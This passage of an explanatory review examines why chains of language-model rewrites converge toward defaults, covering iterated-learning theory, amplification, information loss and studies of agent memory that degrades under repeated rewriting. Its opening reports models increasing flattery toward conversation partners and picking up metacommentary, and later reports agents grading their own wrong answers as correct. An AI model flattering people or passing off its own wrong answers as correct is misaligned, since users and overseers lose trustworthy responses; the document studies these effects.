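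Metacommentary increased most in models talking to Claude Haiku. Flattery increased most in models talking to Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. In general, models that flattered more in self-play received more flattery from other models.

This is the clearest evidence in the study that one model's habits can spread to another, because the trait scores measure a specific change in the partner's messages. But it doesn't show that the change would last beyond the conversation. The partner could still read everything Claude Haiku had written, and replies to remarks about the conversation are likely to be about the conversation too.

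### Opinions settle without simply growing more extreme

Two copies of a model might reinforce each other's opinions until both hold an extreme view. To test this, Ko and Geiping gave each agent a questionnaire after every turn, along with the full conversation, and converted the answers to a stance score from 1 to 5.

When both copies had the neutral role, their stance stabilised at a level that depended on the model. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. These starting tendencies persisted but didn't grow steadily stronger, much as the certainty of the sweetener texts settled at a moderate value.

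In mixed debates, what happened to an assigned opinion depended on the model and its partner. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved toward neutral whichever side they had to argue. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

These results don't rule out polarisation on particular topics. If the reported levels are averages over all 20 topics, they could stay stable even if a model became strongly supportive of some proposals and strongly opposed to others. Separate results for each topic would show whether this happened.

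Stance and style can also change independently. In Grok's debates, the embeddings of the two sides' messages grew more alike while the sides' reported opinions stayed apart.

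## Why do chains converge?

The most developed explanation of convergence comes from research on how languages change when each generation learns from the one before.

### Drifting toward a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior, which gives the updated probabilities:

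P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

For a child learning a language, h might be a possible grammar and d the sentences the child hears. P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is the probability of hearing those sentences if that grammar is correct.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which each learner gets its data from the previous one. All the learners share one prior. Each samples a hypothesis from its posterior, then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the prior is the stationary distribution of such a chain. Late in the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis is that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

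The proof starts with a large set of chains whose hypotheses are distributed according to the prior. The data they produce then have probabilities P(d), and the share of the next learners who pick h is the sum of P(h | d) × P(d) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, this equals the sum of P(d | h) × P(h). Since the values of P(d | h) add up to 1, the sum is P(h), so the distribution of hypotheses stays the same. Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to sample from complicated distributions, alternates in the same way between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis.

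Intuitively, the original data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every step. The data also converge, to the distribution learners would produce if they drew hypotheses directly from the prior. If a rewriting model behaved like these learners, its late texts would resemble what it writes when given the same instruction but no source text.

An exception is a chain with what Griffiths and Kalish call sinks, states it can enter but never leave. If two languages have nothing in common and nobody makes mistakes, speakers of one never produce evidence for the other, so the chain keeps the language it started with.

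### A narrower channel speeds up the drift

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, applied this theory to learners who estimate how often people use each of two words. A similar model with invented numbers shows how fast a chain can move. Suppose a model expects about 80 percent of the statements in a text to be confident and the rest hedged, and that this expectation carries as much weight as ten observed statements. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(8, 2). At each step the model reads ten statements, estimates the share that are confident, and writes ten new ones at that rate. If the previous rate was p, the new one is on average

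(8 + 10p) / 20

A chain that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.45, then 0.625, then 0.7125, and approaches 0.8. Each step halves the remaining distance.

If each step instead passes on 90 statements, the new rate is (8 + 90p) / 100. The first step then reaches only 0.17, and the chain needs about 20 steps to get as far as the other one did in three. In general, with N statements per step, the fraction N / (N + 10) of the distance remains after each step. A narrower channel therefore speeds up the drift, but the average still ends at 0.8. (Individual chains go on varying around that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 if each model samples its estimate from the posterior.)

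Griffiths and Kalish saw the same pattern when they simulated chains with 260 tiny languages. When learners received more data, chains kept each language for longer, but its long-run frequency still matched the prior.

This also suggests how to interpret the straight lines that Perez and colleagues fitted. The attractor's position would be the average of the prior, and its strength would depend on how much evidence each text carries compared with the prior's weight. "Continue" chains keep little evidence of the original wording, so their attraction should be strong, as it was.

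The theorem requires learners to pick hypotheses at random. If they always choose the most probable one, the chain still favours hypotheses with a high prior, but the long-run shares no longer match it. In an example from Griffiths and Kalish, two languages agree on half of all occasions and speakers make errors 5 percent of the time. If the prior gives one language a probability of 60 percent, learners who sample speak it 60 percent of the time in the long run. Learners who always choose the more probable language speak it about 95 percent of the time, and would do so for any prior between 50 and 95 percent. A slight preference can therefore dominate a chain, and the endpoint is weak evidence of how strong the preference was.

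### Do language models behave like these learners?

Experiments on people fit the theory fairly well. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), people learned how one quantity depends on another and passed examples on to the next learner. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they began with, according to the summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). In Reali and Griffiths's experiments, one generation of learners showed no clear bias toward using a single name for each object, but the bias became obvious after a few generations.

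Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to measure what GPT-4 expects. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made another prediction. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps per task at temperature 1 and took the final predictions as samples from the model's prior. This interpretation assumes that the model uses its prompt in a roughly Bayesian way.

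They tested how well one of these priors, on how strongly causes produce or prevent effects, predicted GPT-4's answers to other questions. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. A uniform prior, which treats every causal strength as equally likely, did almost as well for the first kind (0.85) and somewhat worse for the second (0.72), although its prediction error for preventive causes was slightly lower. The chains had recovered real information about GPT-4, but it added little to the predictions.

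In their coin-flipping task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. That prediction set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, which looks strange because the model seems to treat coins as nearly always landing the same way.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it saw, answering 30 out of 100 after three heads in ten. The next ten flips might include two heads or four, and the number of heads keeps changing until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. Of the chains that begin with three heads, 30 percent end at all heads and 70 percent at all tails. This model has no prior about coins, so the extreme results come entirely from chance.

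Cui and Yu propose varying the start to tell the two cases apart, since a chain that samples from a posterior should converge to the same distribution wherever it starts. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coin flips, and its results closely matched the simple rule of repeating the proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B passed. Both Claude models settled around half heads, which is much more sensible for coins. On lifespans, every model passed. So models often behave deterministically even at temperature 1, but this depends on the model and the task. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4.

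A chain can pass the test without converging to the prior. In the two-language example, chains of best-guess learners settle at 95 percent wherever they start, even though the prior is 60 percent.

*PriorProbe* (2026) notes that a chain's endpoint can shift if the experimenter's rule for generating new data doesn't match what the participant assumes. Rewriting chains avoid this mismatch because the model produces every text itself. However, the theorem also assumes that learners interpret data using the same probabilities they use to produce it, and nothing guarantees this for a language model.

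Perez and colleagues prefer not to use the word "prior" for a model. Their method also differs from the Bayesian theory in following a trait of the text, such as toxicity, rather than a learner's hypothesis. The theory becomes circular if "prior" just means the place where the chain ended, so it can explain convergence only if the prior is measured independently of the chain.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) describe one way to estimate a model's prior in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They asked small Gemma and Llama models how far someone had shifted the alphabet to encode a string of random letters. All 26 answers were equally plausible, but each model had its own pattern of preferences, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to each answer. They treat the estimated prior as a summary of behaviour and do not assume that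 the models carry out Bayesian inference. One could estimate a model's prior before running a chain, then check whether the chain converges to it.

Learners may not need to be Bayesian to produce these dynamics. Guo and colleagues cite work by Ferdinand and others in which non-Bayesian learners produced similar dynamics because they too learned and reproduced imperfectly.

### Small biases that grow

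In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the spiritual conversations between Claude instances by comparing them to repeated image copying. Users asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photo, then to reproduce the result, and so on, until the people in the photos had become monstrous caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias toward adding diversity, which is nearly invisible in one image but builds up over a hundred. Once everyone in the picture is Black, the same bias can only exaggerate their features.

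In what Alexander calls "just a theory", training Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious gave it a personality that is "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to bring up consciousness and bliss. Answering a question about flatworm genetics suppresses this tendency. When two instances talk without a task, nothing suppresses it, so each reply can build on the last.

Amplification and convergence to a prior predict different paths. In the Beta example, the chain slows down as it approaches 0.8. With amplification, if every reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the original message. This growth stops only when it reaches a limit, such as a message with no words left in it, so the endpoint can be far more extreme than anything the model normally writes.

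This account fits Anthropic's suggestion that each reply is slightly more enthusiastic than the last, and it fits the near-empty messages at the end. It fits the change of topic less well, because nearly all of the conversations turned to consciousness soon after they began, so the tendency was strong from the start in that setting. Amplification also doesn't describe chains in general. Ghafouri and Ferrara's most confident texts became less confident, and opinions in Ko and Geiping's neutral debates levelled off.

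The account is also easy to fit to any result after the fact. Later Claude models ended their conversations with a single emoji or with endless goodbyes, and one could explain each ending by proposing a slight bias toward it. To test the account, researchers would have to measure the bias in many single replies and use it to predict where conversations between two instances end up.

### Text that the model finds predictable

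A model tends to replace unusual wording with wording to which it assigns a higher probability. The next rewrite then starts from more predictable text, and an unusual phrase is unlikely to return once lost. If this process reinforces itself, the chain should settle into wording that the model readily reproduces. Perplexity falls in paraphrase chains, as one would expect from this process.

Geng and colleagues had two models repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue", always choosing the most probable next word. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", so the original sentence was part of its cycle. Llama-3.1-8B moved to "The story commences with a prologue" and then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". With random sampling, chains usually took longer to repeat. Whole paragraphs rarely came back word for word within 50 steps, but individual sentences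 often did.

Predictability explains why a chain stops producing new wording, but not why texts on different subjects become similar in tone. It also seems to imply that a lower temperature would strengthen convergence. This holds for exact repetition in Geng and colleagues' experiments, but not for Perez and colleagues' measure of attractor strength, which random variation can also raise.

Falling perplexity doesn't distinguish this account from the Bayesian one either, because text close to a model's prior should also be easy for it to predict. A better test would start with an angry letter that the model wrote on request. Because the model already assigns it a high probability, the letter should stay angry if predictability alone drives the chain, but become calmer if the model has a default tone.

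### One register from training

Companies train models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, which may favour a calm, helpful and orderly register. This could explain why anger fades from the text as a chain proceeds, and why models from different companies sometimes end up sounding similar. It is also consistent with endpoints changing between versions of a model, as they did for Claude.

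The best direct evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who compared base and instruction-trained models and found that instruction training didn't clearly move the attractors for toxicity or positivity. They suggest that the base models may already have been close to human preferences on both properties because of how developers selected the training data. Base models also have attractors, so instruction training can't be the only reason that chains converge.

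The instruction-training explanation also overlaps with the Bayesian account. Griffiths and Kalish define a prior broadly, as whatever determines how much evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. Instruction training could be one source of a model's prior, or of the small bias that Alexander describes. It would then explain why the model prefers a certain register, while the other accounts explain how that preference affects the text over repeated rewrites.

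### Losing information about the source

Chains can also become more alike without any preference at all. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, to models that receive evidence once and then work only from their own outputs. If E is the evidence and O(t) is the text at step t, then

I(E; O(t+1)) ≤ I(E; O(t))

where I measures how much one thing reveals about the other. Once the source is out of reach, a later step can preserve information about it or lose it, but cannot add any.

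Geng and colleagues state a related result for two sets of chains that start from different texts and follow the same rewriting rule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets, can never increase, but it may stay the same. A model that copies perfectly preserves every difference, and chains that fall into separate sinks or keep cycling may never become alike.

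This argument is the hardest to dispute, but it doesn't predict the direction of change. In the coin-flipping model that repeats the proportion it saw, chains lose information about where they started, but their average stays the same. Chains that start with three heads in ten flips end at all heads 30 percent of the time and at all tails otherwise, so the average is still three in ten. In the Beta example, the average moves toward 0.8. Averaging many chains can therefore reveal a pull that a single chain's drift cannot.

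A rewrite can lose information about its source and still be more accurate than the source. For example, when a model corrects a misspelled word or a wrong date, it removes evidence of what the source said.

The limit applies only while nothing new enters the chain. Suppose each model in the Beta example also reads ten new statements from a source in which only 10 percent are confident. The average then settles at 0.45, halfway between the source's 0.1 and the prior's 0.8. For the same reason, *The Reasoning Trap* proposes going back to the original evidence at every checking step.

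Performance can even improve along a chain of people if each of them gathers evidence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved about as quickly as individuals who had unlimited lives.

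Agents that summarise their work fall between these cases. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a summary cannot contain more information about the state of a task than the history it summarises. But their agents received a new observation at every turn. In successful runs, the model's uncertainty about the task fell as evidence came in, while in failed runs it generally stayed the same or rose.

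### Which observations separate the explanations?

Several of the main findings fit every explanation. Others count against one of them, at least as a complete account.

| Observation | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Differences between starting texts fade | None of them |
| Open-ended instructions strengthen attraction | None of them |
| Models end in different places under the same instructions | Information loss alone |
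| Relayed texts gain invented details | Information loss alone |
| Certainty approaches a middle value from above and below | Amplification toward an extreme |
| Base models have attractors too | Instruction training as the only cause |
| Different sentences settle into different cycles | A prior that quickly erases the starting text |

The certainty result is good evidence that text moves toward a default from both sides, but it doesn't show that models sample from a Bayesian posterior. A more specific test would vary only how much text each step passes on. If models sample, chains should reach the same endpoint at different speeds, but if they choose the best guess, the endpoint can change.

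Another test could build on the lighthouse stories that models wrote from minimal prompts. Researchers could measure the share of one model's stories from such prompts that contain a lighthouse, a keeper or the name Elias. They could then start chains from stories on other subjects and have the model write a new story inspired by the previous one for hundreds of steps. If the chains sample from the model's prior, the share among late stories should approach the share among single outputs. If repetition amplifies the preference, the late share should be well above the single-output share. The comparison would need care because asking for a story inspired by another may itself change the prior.

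## What happens to an agent's memory when the agent keeps rewriting it?

Unlike the texts in most chain experiments, an agent's notes take in new experience at every session. Researchers can also test whether the notes still help the agent with its tasks. Several 2026 studies ran such tests, and most found that notes get worse as models keep rewriting them.

But notes can get worse without moving toward an attractor. Suppose one agent's notes begin with advice on cooking and another's with advice on cleaning. If each agent garbles its notes a little more at every rewrite, errors accumulate and both agents do worse, but their notes may not become more alike. Attraction would mean that notes that began differently end up similar. This need not do any harm, since two agents could converge on the same good advice. Most of the experiments measured accuracy, which can reveal accumulating error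 but not attraction.

### Notes that help at first

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes on lessons from completed tasks. A model updated the notes after each task or small batch of tasks. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based games, purchases in a simulated online shop, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule for transforming coloured grids from a few examples.

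The notes usually helped at first. In the science game, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined through step 100, sometimes falling below the score without memory. In the online shop, GPT-5.4-mini had a success rate of 0.64 with notes based on 8 past episodes, but only 0.20 with notes based on 128, the same as with no memory.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote notes from correct solutions to 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that it had already solved without memory. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, its accuracy on those puzzles stayed at the ceiling, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated the notes after every puzzle, they made it fail puzzles it could solve without them, and accuracy fell to 52.6 percent by round 10.

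The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0 percent with batched consolidation and 55.8 percent with streamed updates. That 14-point gap is too large to be noise, but the original gap was over 40. They had also chosen the 19 puzzles because the model solved all of them. If some of those successes were luck, the model would tend to do worse on a second attempt, with or without notes. A larger test on 33 puzzles avoids this problem if we compare only the scores with notes. Accuracy fell from 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles to 38.5 percent after ten.

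They also tested a general-purpose coding agent that managed its own memory and could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes. They ran it with four models, each at its maximum reasoning budget. The table gives the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
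| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Measuring the decline from the best score exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. GPT-5.5's initial gain of 2 points, for example, amounts to one puzzle. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek scored 10 points lower than they did without memory, GLM scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher. The same caution applies to the finding that seven published memory systems each fell from their peak in at least one setting.

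Long prompts don't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

### Which part of the update does the damage?

The agents' experience was useful when left unedited. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6 percent of puzzles in the ARC-AGI stream when it could read the original solutions, compared with 38.6 percent without memory. In the household game, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91 percent of the time with a collection of past episodes, and between 57 and 75 percent with three methods that distil lessons from those episodes. A model had already summarised each episode once, so summarising isn't always harmful. There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best with one of the lesson-writing methods on a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps.

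To find out what goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do when it updated its notes after each puzzle.

| Update rule | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions | 76.6% |

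They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding edits and deletions raised the score by only 6.8 points, and the score with rewriting varied by about that much between repeated runs. Hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20. This suggests that much of the harm came from old notes influencing new ones, which is also why transmission chains drift. Hiding the earlier notes no longer helped when the model handled eight puzzles at a time, which reduced the number of updates from 400 to 50.

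Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which the notes go wrong:

- **Misgrouping.** The model merges lessons from tasks that have different rules. When it could keep original examples, it eventually built a store covering all six puzzle types, but this took 568 examples. When it had to consolidate after every eight, it often combined different types.
- **Interference.** Rewriting strips out the conditions under which a lesson applies, so the lesson misleads the agent on similar tasks. Over 15 science tasks, notes that combined all the tasks so far gathered overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as notes on the current task alone.
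- **Overfitting.** If the agent sees only one kind of problem, its notes come to fit those particular examples. They still work on exact repeats but fail on simple variations.

All three can make notes worse without making different agents' notes more alike.

### Plans that turn into facts

Notes about people can go wrong in similar ways. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that models had written about long conversations. About a fifth were still unsupported after a search of the earlier conversation for more evidence. In one conversation, a woman hoped to start a sports academy, but the note described her as actively building it. In another, a man said he was learning the violin and had played the piano for four months, but he was recorded as having played the violin for four months.

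Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated extraction and consolidation. The table shows how often the notes were wrong about when an event happened, and about whether it was planned, uncertain or real.

| Model and type of error | At extraction | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, planned or real | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, planned or real | 12.0% | 92.6% |

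They call this trend descriptive, not causal, because the set of notes, the writing model's settings and the range of cited passages also changed between rounds. So some of the increase may be due to which notes were in the sample at round 4.

These percentages count errors without giving their direction. The notes are moving toward a default in which everything has already happened if plans usually become accomplished facts, as in the sports academy example, but are only getting less accurate if the reverse happens just as often. Qwen's notes were wrong more often than the roughly two-thirds expected from choosing at random between planned, uncertain and real, which hints at a preferred direction. But this comparison fails if the measure also counts notes that left the information out.

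Wrong notes can strongly affect later answers. Liu and Zhao gave models the same context with one note either correct, distorted or missing. Compared with the correct note, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama. Removing the note raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that required its information.

These figures are close to a worst case, because each question targeted the detail that the researchers had changed or removed. They show that the models trusted the note when they had little other information, but not how often such errors matter in ordinary use. The models also didn't write new notes based on their wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether one distortion leads to others.

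### Knowledge passed along a chain of agents

Sometimes an agent has to write notes before it fully understands the task. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tests this case with 56 small text-based worlds that have hidden rules. In one, lamps show how the agent must set two dials, and the agent has to press buttons in the right order before everything stops. The worlds use invented names so that models can't rely on what they learned in training.

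Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives, so an agent can reuse a general rule but not a remembered route. In one setup the study tested, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters, then used that note and its own life to write the next note.

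All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. Over lives 5 to 8, GPT-6-astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 as a single agent, while GPT-5.6-luna averaged 1.94 and 2.52. Depending on the model, the chain lost 19 to 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. By the eighth life, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after two and a half to four lives.

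The designers could state each world's rules in 300 characters, and every model averaged at least 4.6 with those notes, so the length limit wasn't the main problem. Two further conditions helped show where the loss occurred. The table shows GPT-6.1-sol's scores on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| What each new life starts with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
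| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, without a note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own history | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss, and summarising earlier summaries caused a larger loss than summarising the full record. Using the ten worst worlds probably exaggerates the effect, since some of them will rank there partly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, summarising the full record recovered 61 percent of GPT-6.1-sol's loss, compared with 70 percent on these ten.

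The notes themselves levelled off in a way that resembles an attractor. GPT-6.1-sol's notes stated 30 percent of the rules correctly after the first life and 50 percent by the fifth, then stayed there. When a rule was correct in one note, it was correct in the next 89 percent of the time. When a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time. If r is the share of rules stated correctly, and we treat every rule that isn't correct as missing, then

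r(t+1) = 0.89 × r(t) + 0.14 × (1 − r(t))

The equation settles at 0.14 / (0.11 + 0.14) = 0.56, a little above the observed level. This agreement isn't an independent test, because the rates come from the same notes. The equation also predicts that a chain starting with the designers' complete note would lose rules until it reached the same level, but none of the study's conditions tested this. The plateau may instead come from a mixture of easy rules, which almost every agent rediscovers, and hard ones, which no agent can work out in a single life.

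The study compares this loss with iterated learning, and its results fit that theory's prediction that a chain of learners loses evidence. When a rule takes several lives to work out, the agent at first has only puzzling observations. If it doesn't see that they matter, it leaves them out of its note.

The theory also predicts drift toward a prior, but the results don't show it because the study did not measure the models' expectations. Each life also supplied new evidence, so the chains could keep improving.

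GPT-6.1-sol misstated only 6 percent of the rules in its later notes. In the ten worlds with the largest loss, however, false claims made up 18 percent of the notes' content and true rules only 16 percent. The study ran three chains per model in most worlds. If the same false claims appeared in a model's separate chains for the same world, that would suggest that the model was filling gaps with what it expected.

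### Do different memories become alike?

A direct test of attraction would give several agents different starting notes and check whether the notes become more similar. However, shared experience could also make them more similar. Two agents that do the same household chores should both learn that a fridge cools things, even if the model has no bias toward writing that. The test would therefore also have to vary the tasks and the models to see which determines the final content of the notes.

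Some examples from Zhang and colleagues are suggestive, although they did not design their experiments for this purpose. In one run of the household game, GPT-5-nano rewrote a set of good notes 200 times. At the end, 21 of the 38 notes began with nearly the same instruction, to always light objects with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test episodes involved looking at something under a lamp. Useful advice about how cooling differs from heating had disappeared, and two notes were identical.

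This looks like drift toward a favourite piece of advice, but the evidence is from only one run. Another run used the same model and game but only one type of task per update, and at stage 169 its 50 notes merged into one. The largest model tested with these notes then completed 24 of the 48 episodes, down from 37. By the next stage there were two notes again, so the single note was not a stable endpoint.

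In two runs with GPT-5.4 on the same six types of puzzle, the memory also lost variety, but different strategies survived. After ten passes through 19 puzzles, the only strategy left was for hollowing out objects inside a frame. After one pass through 250 puzzles, two strategies were left, both about keeping objects with the most common shape. Repeated rewriting may generally narrow an agent's memory, even if the surviving advice varies. The two runs used different sequences of puzzles, so we can't tell from them how much the final memory depends on the model.

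Notes may also converge in style. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a single puzzle whose rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", while the last referred to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains similarly turned people's views into abstract frameworks. But this is a single chain of notes, and notes that began in another style might not change the same way.

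The notes within one agent's memory may also grow alike, making the right one harder to find. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested this with 805 saved memories from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If growing similarity caused accuracy to fall, the similarity should appear first. The average similarity between notes gave no advance warning, but this is a weak test because the researchers could date both changes in only seven series. In a secondary analysis, notes did move closer to their nearest neighbours before accuracy fell, but the number of notes gave just as much warning.

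Gupta and colleagues also ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks. Memories with a size limit, including one that a model kept rewriting, showed no catastrophic decline. The only collapse occurred when an unlimited store outgrew the model's input limit. The experiment tested only one task order, so a slow decline remains possible, but the result shows that frequent rewriting doesn't always ruin a memory.

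The shape of a memory's decline can also help show whether it is approaching an attractor. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than in proportion to the number of summaries, because a stored mistake affects what goes into the next one. A chain approaching an attractor should change less with each rewrite. Few benchmarks measure the whole decline, and a single figure can't distinguish between these patterns. For example, *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that only 36.3 percent of procedural corrections survived compaction.

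### An attractor for the rate of error

Errors that accumulate in an agent's memory can settle at a stable level. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that store past answers, grade them without outside help, and reuse the ones they mark as correct. In the paper's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its own wrong answers as correct, and GPT-5.4 marked 41 percent. Wrong answers that pass this check become trusted examples and lead to more wrong answers.

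Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how strongly wrong memories mislead it. If the agent accepts a fraction ℓ of its wrong answers and a fraction s of its right ones, the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

q(p) = ℓe / (ℓe + s(1 − e))

The memory settles where q(p) = p. With invented values of 0.4 for both e₀ and κ, 0.5 for ℓ and 1 for s, an agent that starts with a clean memory gets 25 percent of its new entries wrong. These cause further errors, and the share of wrong memories rises until it reaches 38 percent. If 60 percent of the memories are wrong at the start, only 47 percent of the new entries are wrong, so the share falls toward 38 percent.

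Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities for an agent that writes database queries, and report that the predicted level matched the share of wrong memories they observed. One match doesn't show that memories with different starting error rates would converge to that level. The theory also assumes that new entries gradually replace the influence of old ones. Deleting a known mistake may not be enough to speed this up, because later entries that were based on it remain, as *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out.

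This attractor is the share of memories that are wrong, so two agents could both settle at 38 percent while remembering entirely different mistakes.

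## Which features of a memory system weaken the pull of the model's defaults?

In a telephone chain, the model has only the previous version of the text to work from, whereas an agent also receives new evidence at each session. Its memory system may keep the original records, so that a later session can recover a detail that the notes have lost. It may rewrite only some of the notes, and a note that stays untouched can't drift. The agent also acts on its notes, so a bad note may cause a failure that exposes it. (This catches only errors that affect the task. A note that has merely become blander may never cause a failure.)

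### Two pulls on one note

A simple model shows how much new evidence matters. Let x(t) be some property of a note at session t, such as how certain it sounds on a scale from 0 to 10. Let d be the model's default and e the value that the evidence supports. Each session moves the note part of the way toward both:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(d − x(t)) + b(e − x(t))

Here a is the strength of the pull toward the default and b the strength of the pull toward the evidence. The note stops moving when the two pulls cancel, so that a(d − x) + b(e − x) = 0. Solving for x gives the equilibrium:

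x = (ad + be) / (a + b)

The certainty of Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts settled at 4.4. If d is set to that value and the evidence supports a value of 8, then with invented pulls of a = 0.1 toward the default and b = 0.3 toward the evidence, the note settles at 7.1. With no evidence, b = 0 and it settles at 4.4. The starting value affects neither result.

Only the ratio of the two pulls affects where the note settles. If both are halved, the note moves more slowly but still settles at 7.1, so a gentler rewrite helps only if it weakens the pull toward the model's defaults (a) more than the other pull (b).

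The same numbers give a rough idea of what other update rules would do.

| Update rule | Long-run value of the note |
|---|---|
| Rewrite every session, evidence every session | 7.1 |
| Rewrite every session, no evidence | 4.4 |
| Rewrite every session, evidence every tenth session | moves between 4.9 and 5.8 |
| Edit the note only when evidence about it arrives | 7.1 |
| No new evidence, but restore the note from the log after every ten rewrites | moves between 5.7 and 8 |
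| Write the note afresh from the log every session | 7.6 |

The third row may be the most realistic for full rewriting. A memory covers many subjects, and one session adds evidence about only a few of them. If the model rewrites the whole memory every session, the default pulls on every note each time, while evidence pulls on any given note only occasionally.

Nobody has measured a and b for a real agent, and they probably vary between notes. The model doesn't account for evidence that is wrong, or for the right value changing when a user moves house or changes their mind. It describes properties that can move in both directions, so it doesn't cover a lost phone number, and it doesn't include sudden changes. It also treats the evidence as independent of the notes, although an agent's notes affect what it does and therefore what it observes.

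### Small edits instead of full rewrites

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that collapsed in a single step. An agent was learning to carry out tasks in everyday apps, and a model rewrote all of the agent's notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. One step later the notes had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent reached with no notes.

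Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this "context collapse". It is one case from one memory system, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Losing 99 percent of the text at once also looks more like the chess chain that suddenly turned into hashtags than like a steady pull. They also cite a result closer to an attractor. When researchers repeatedly optimised prompts for writing software tests, they kept getting nearly the same generic instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

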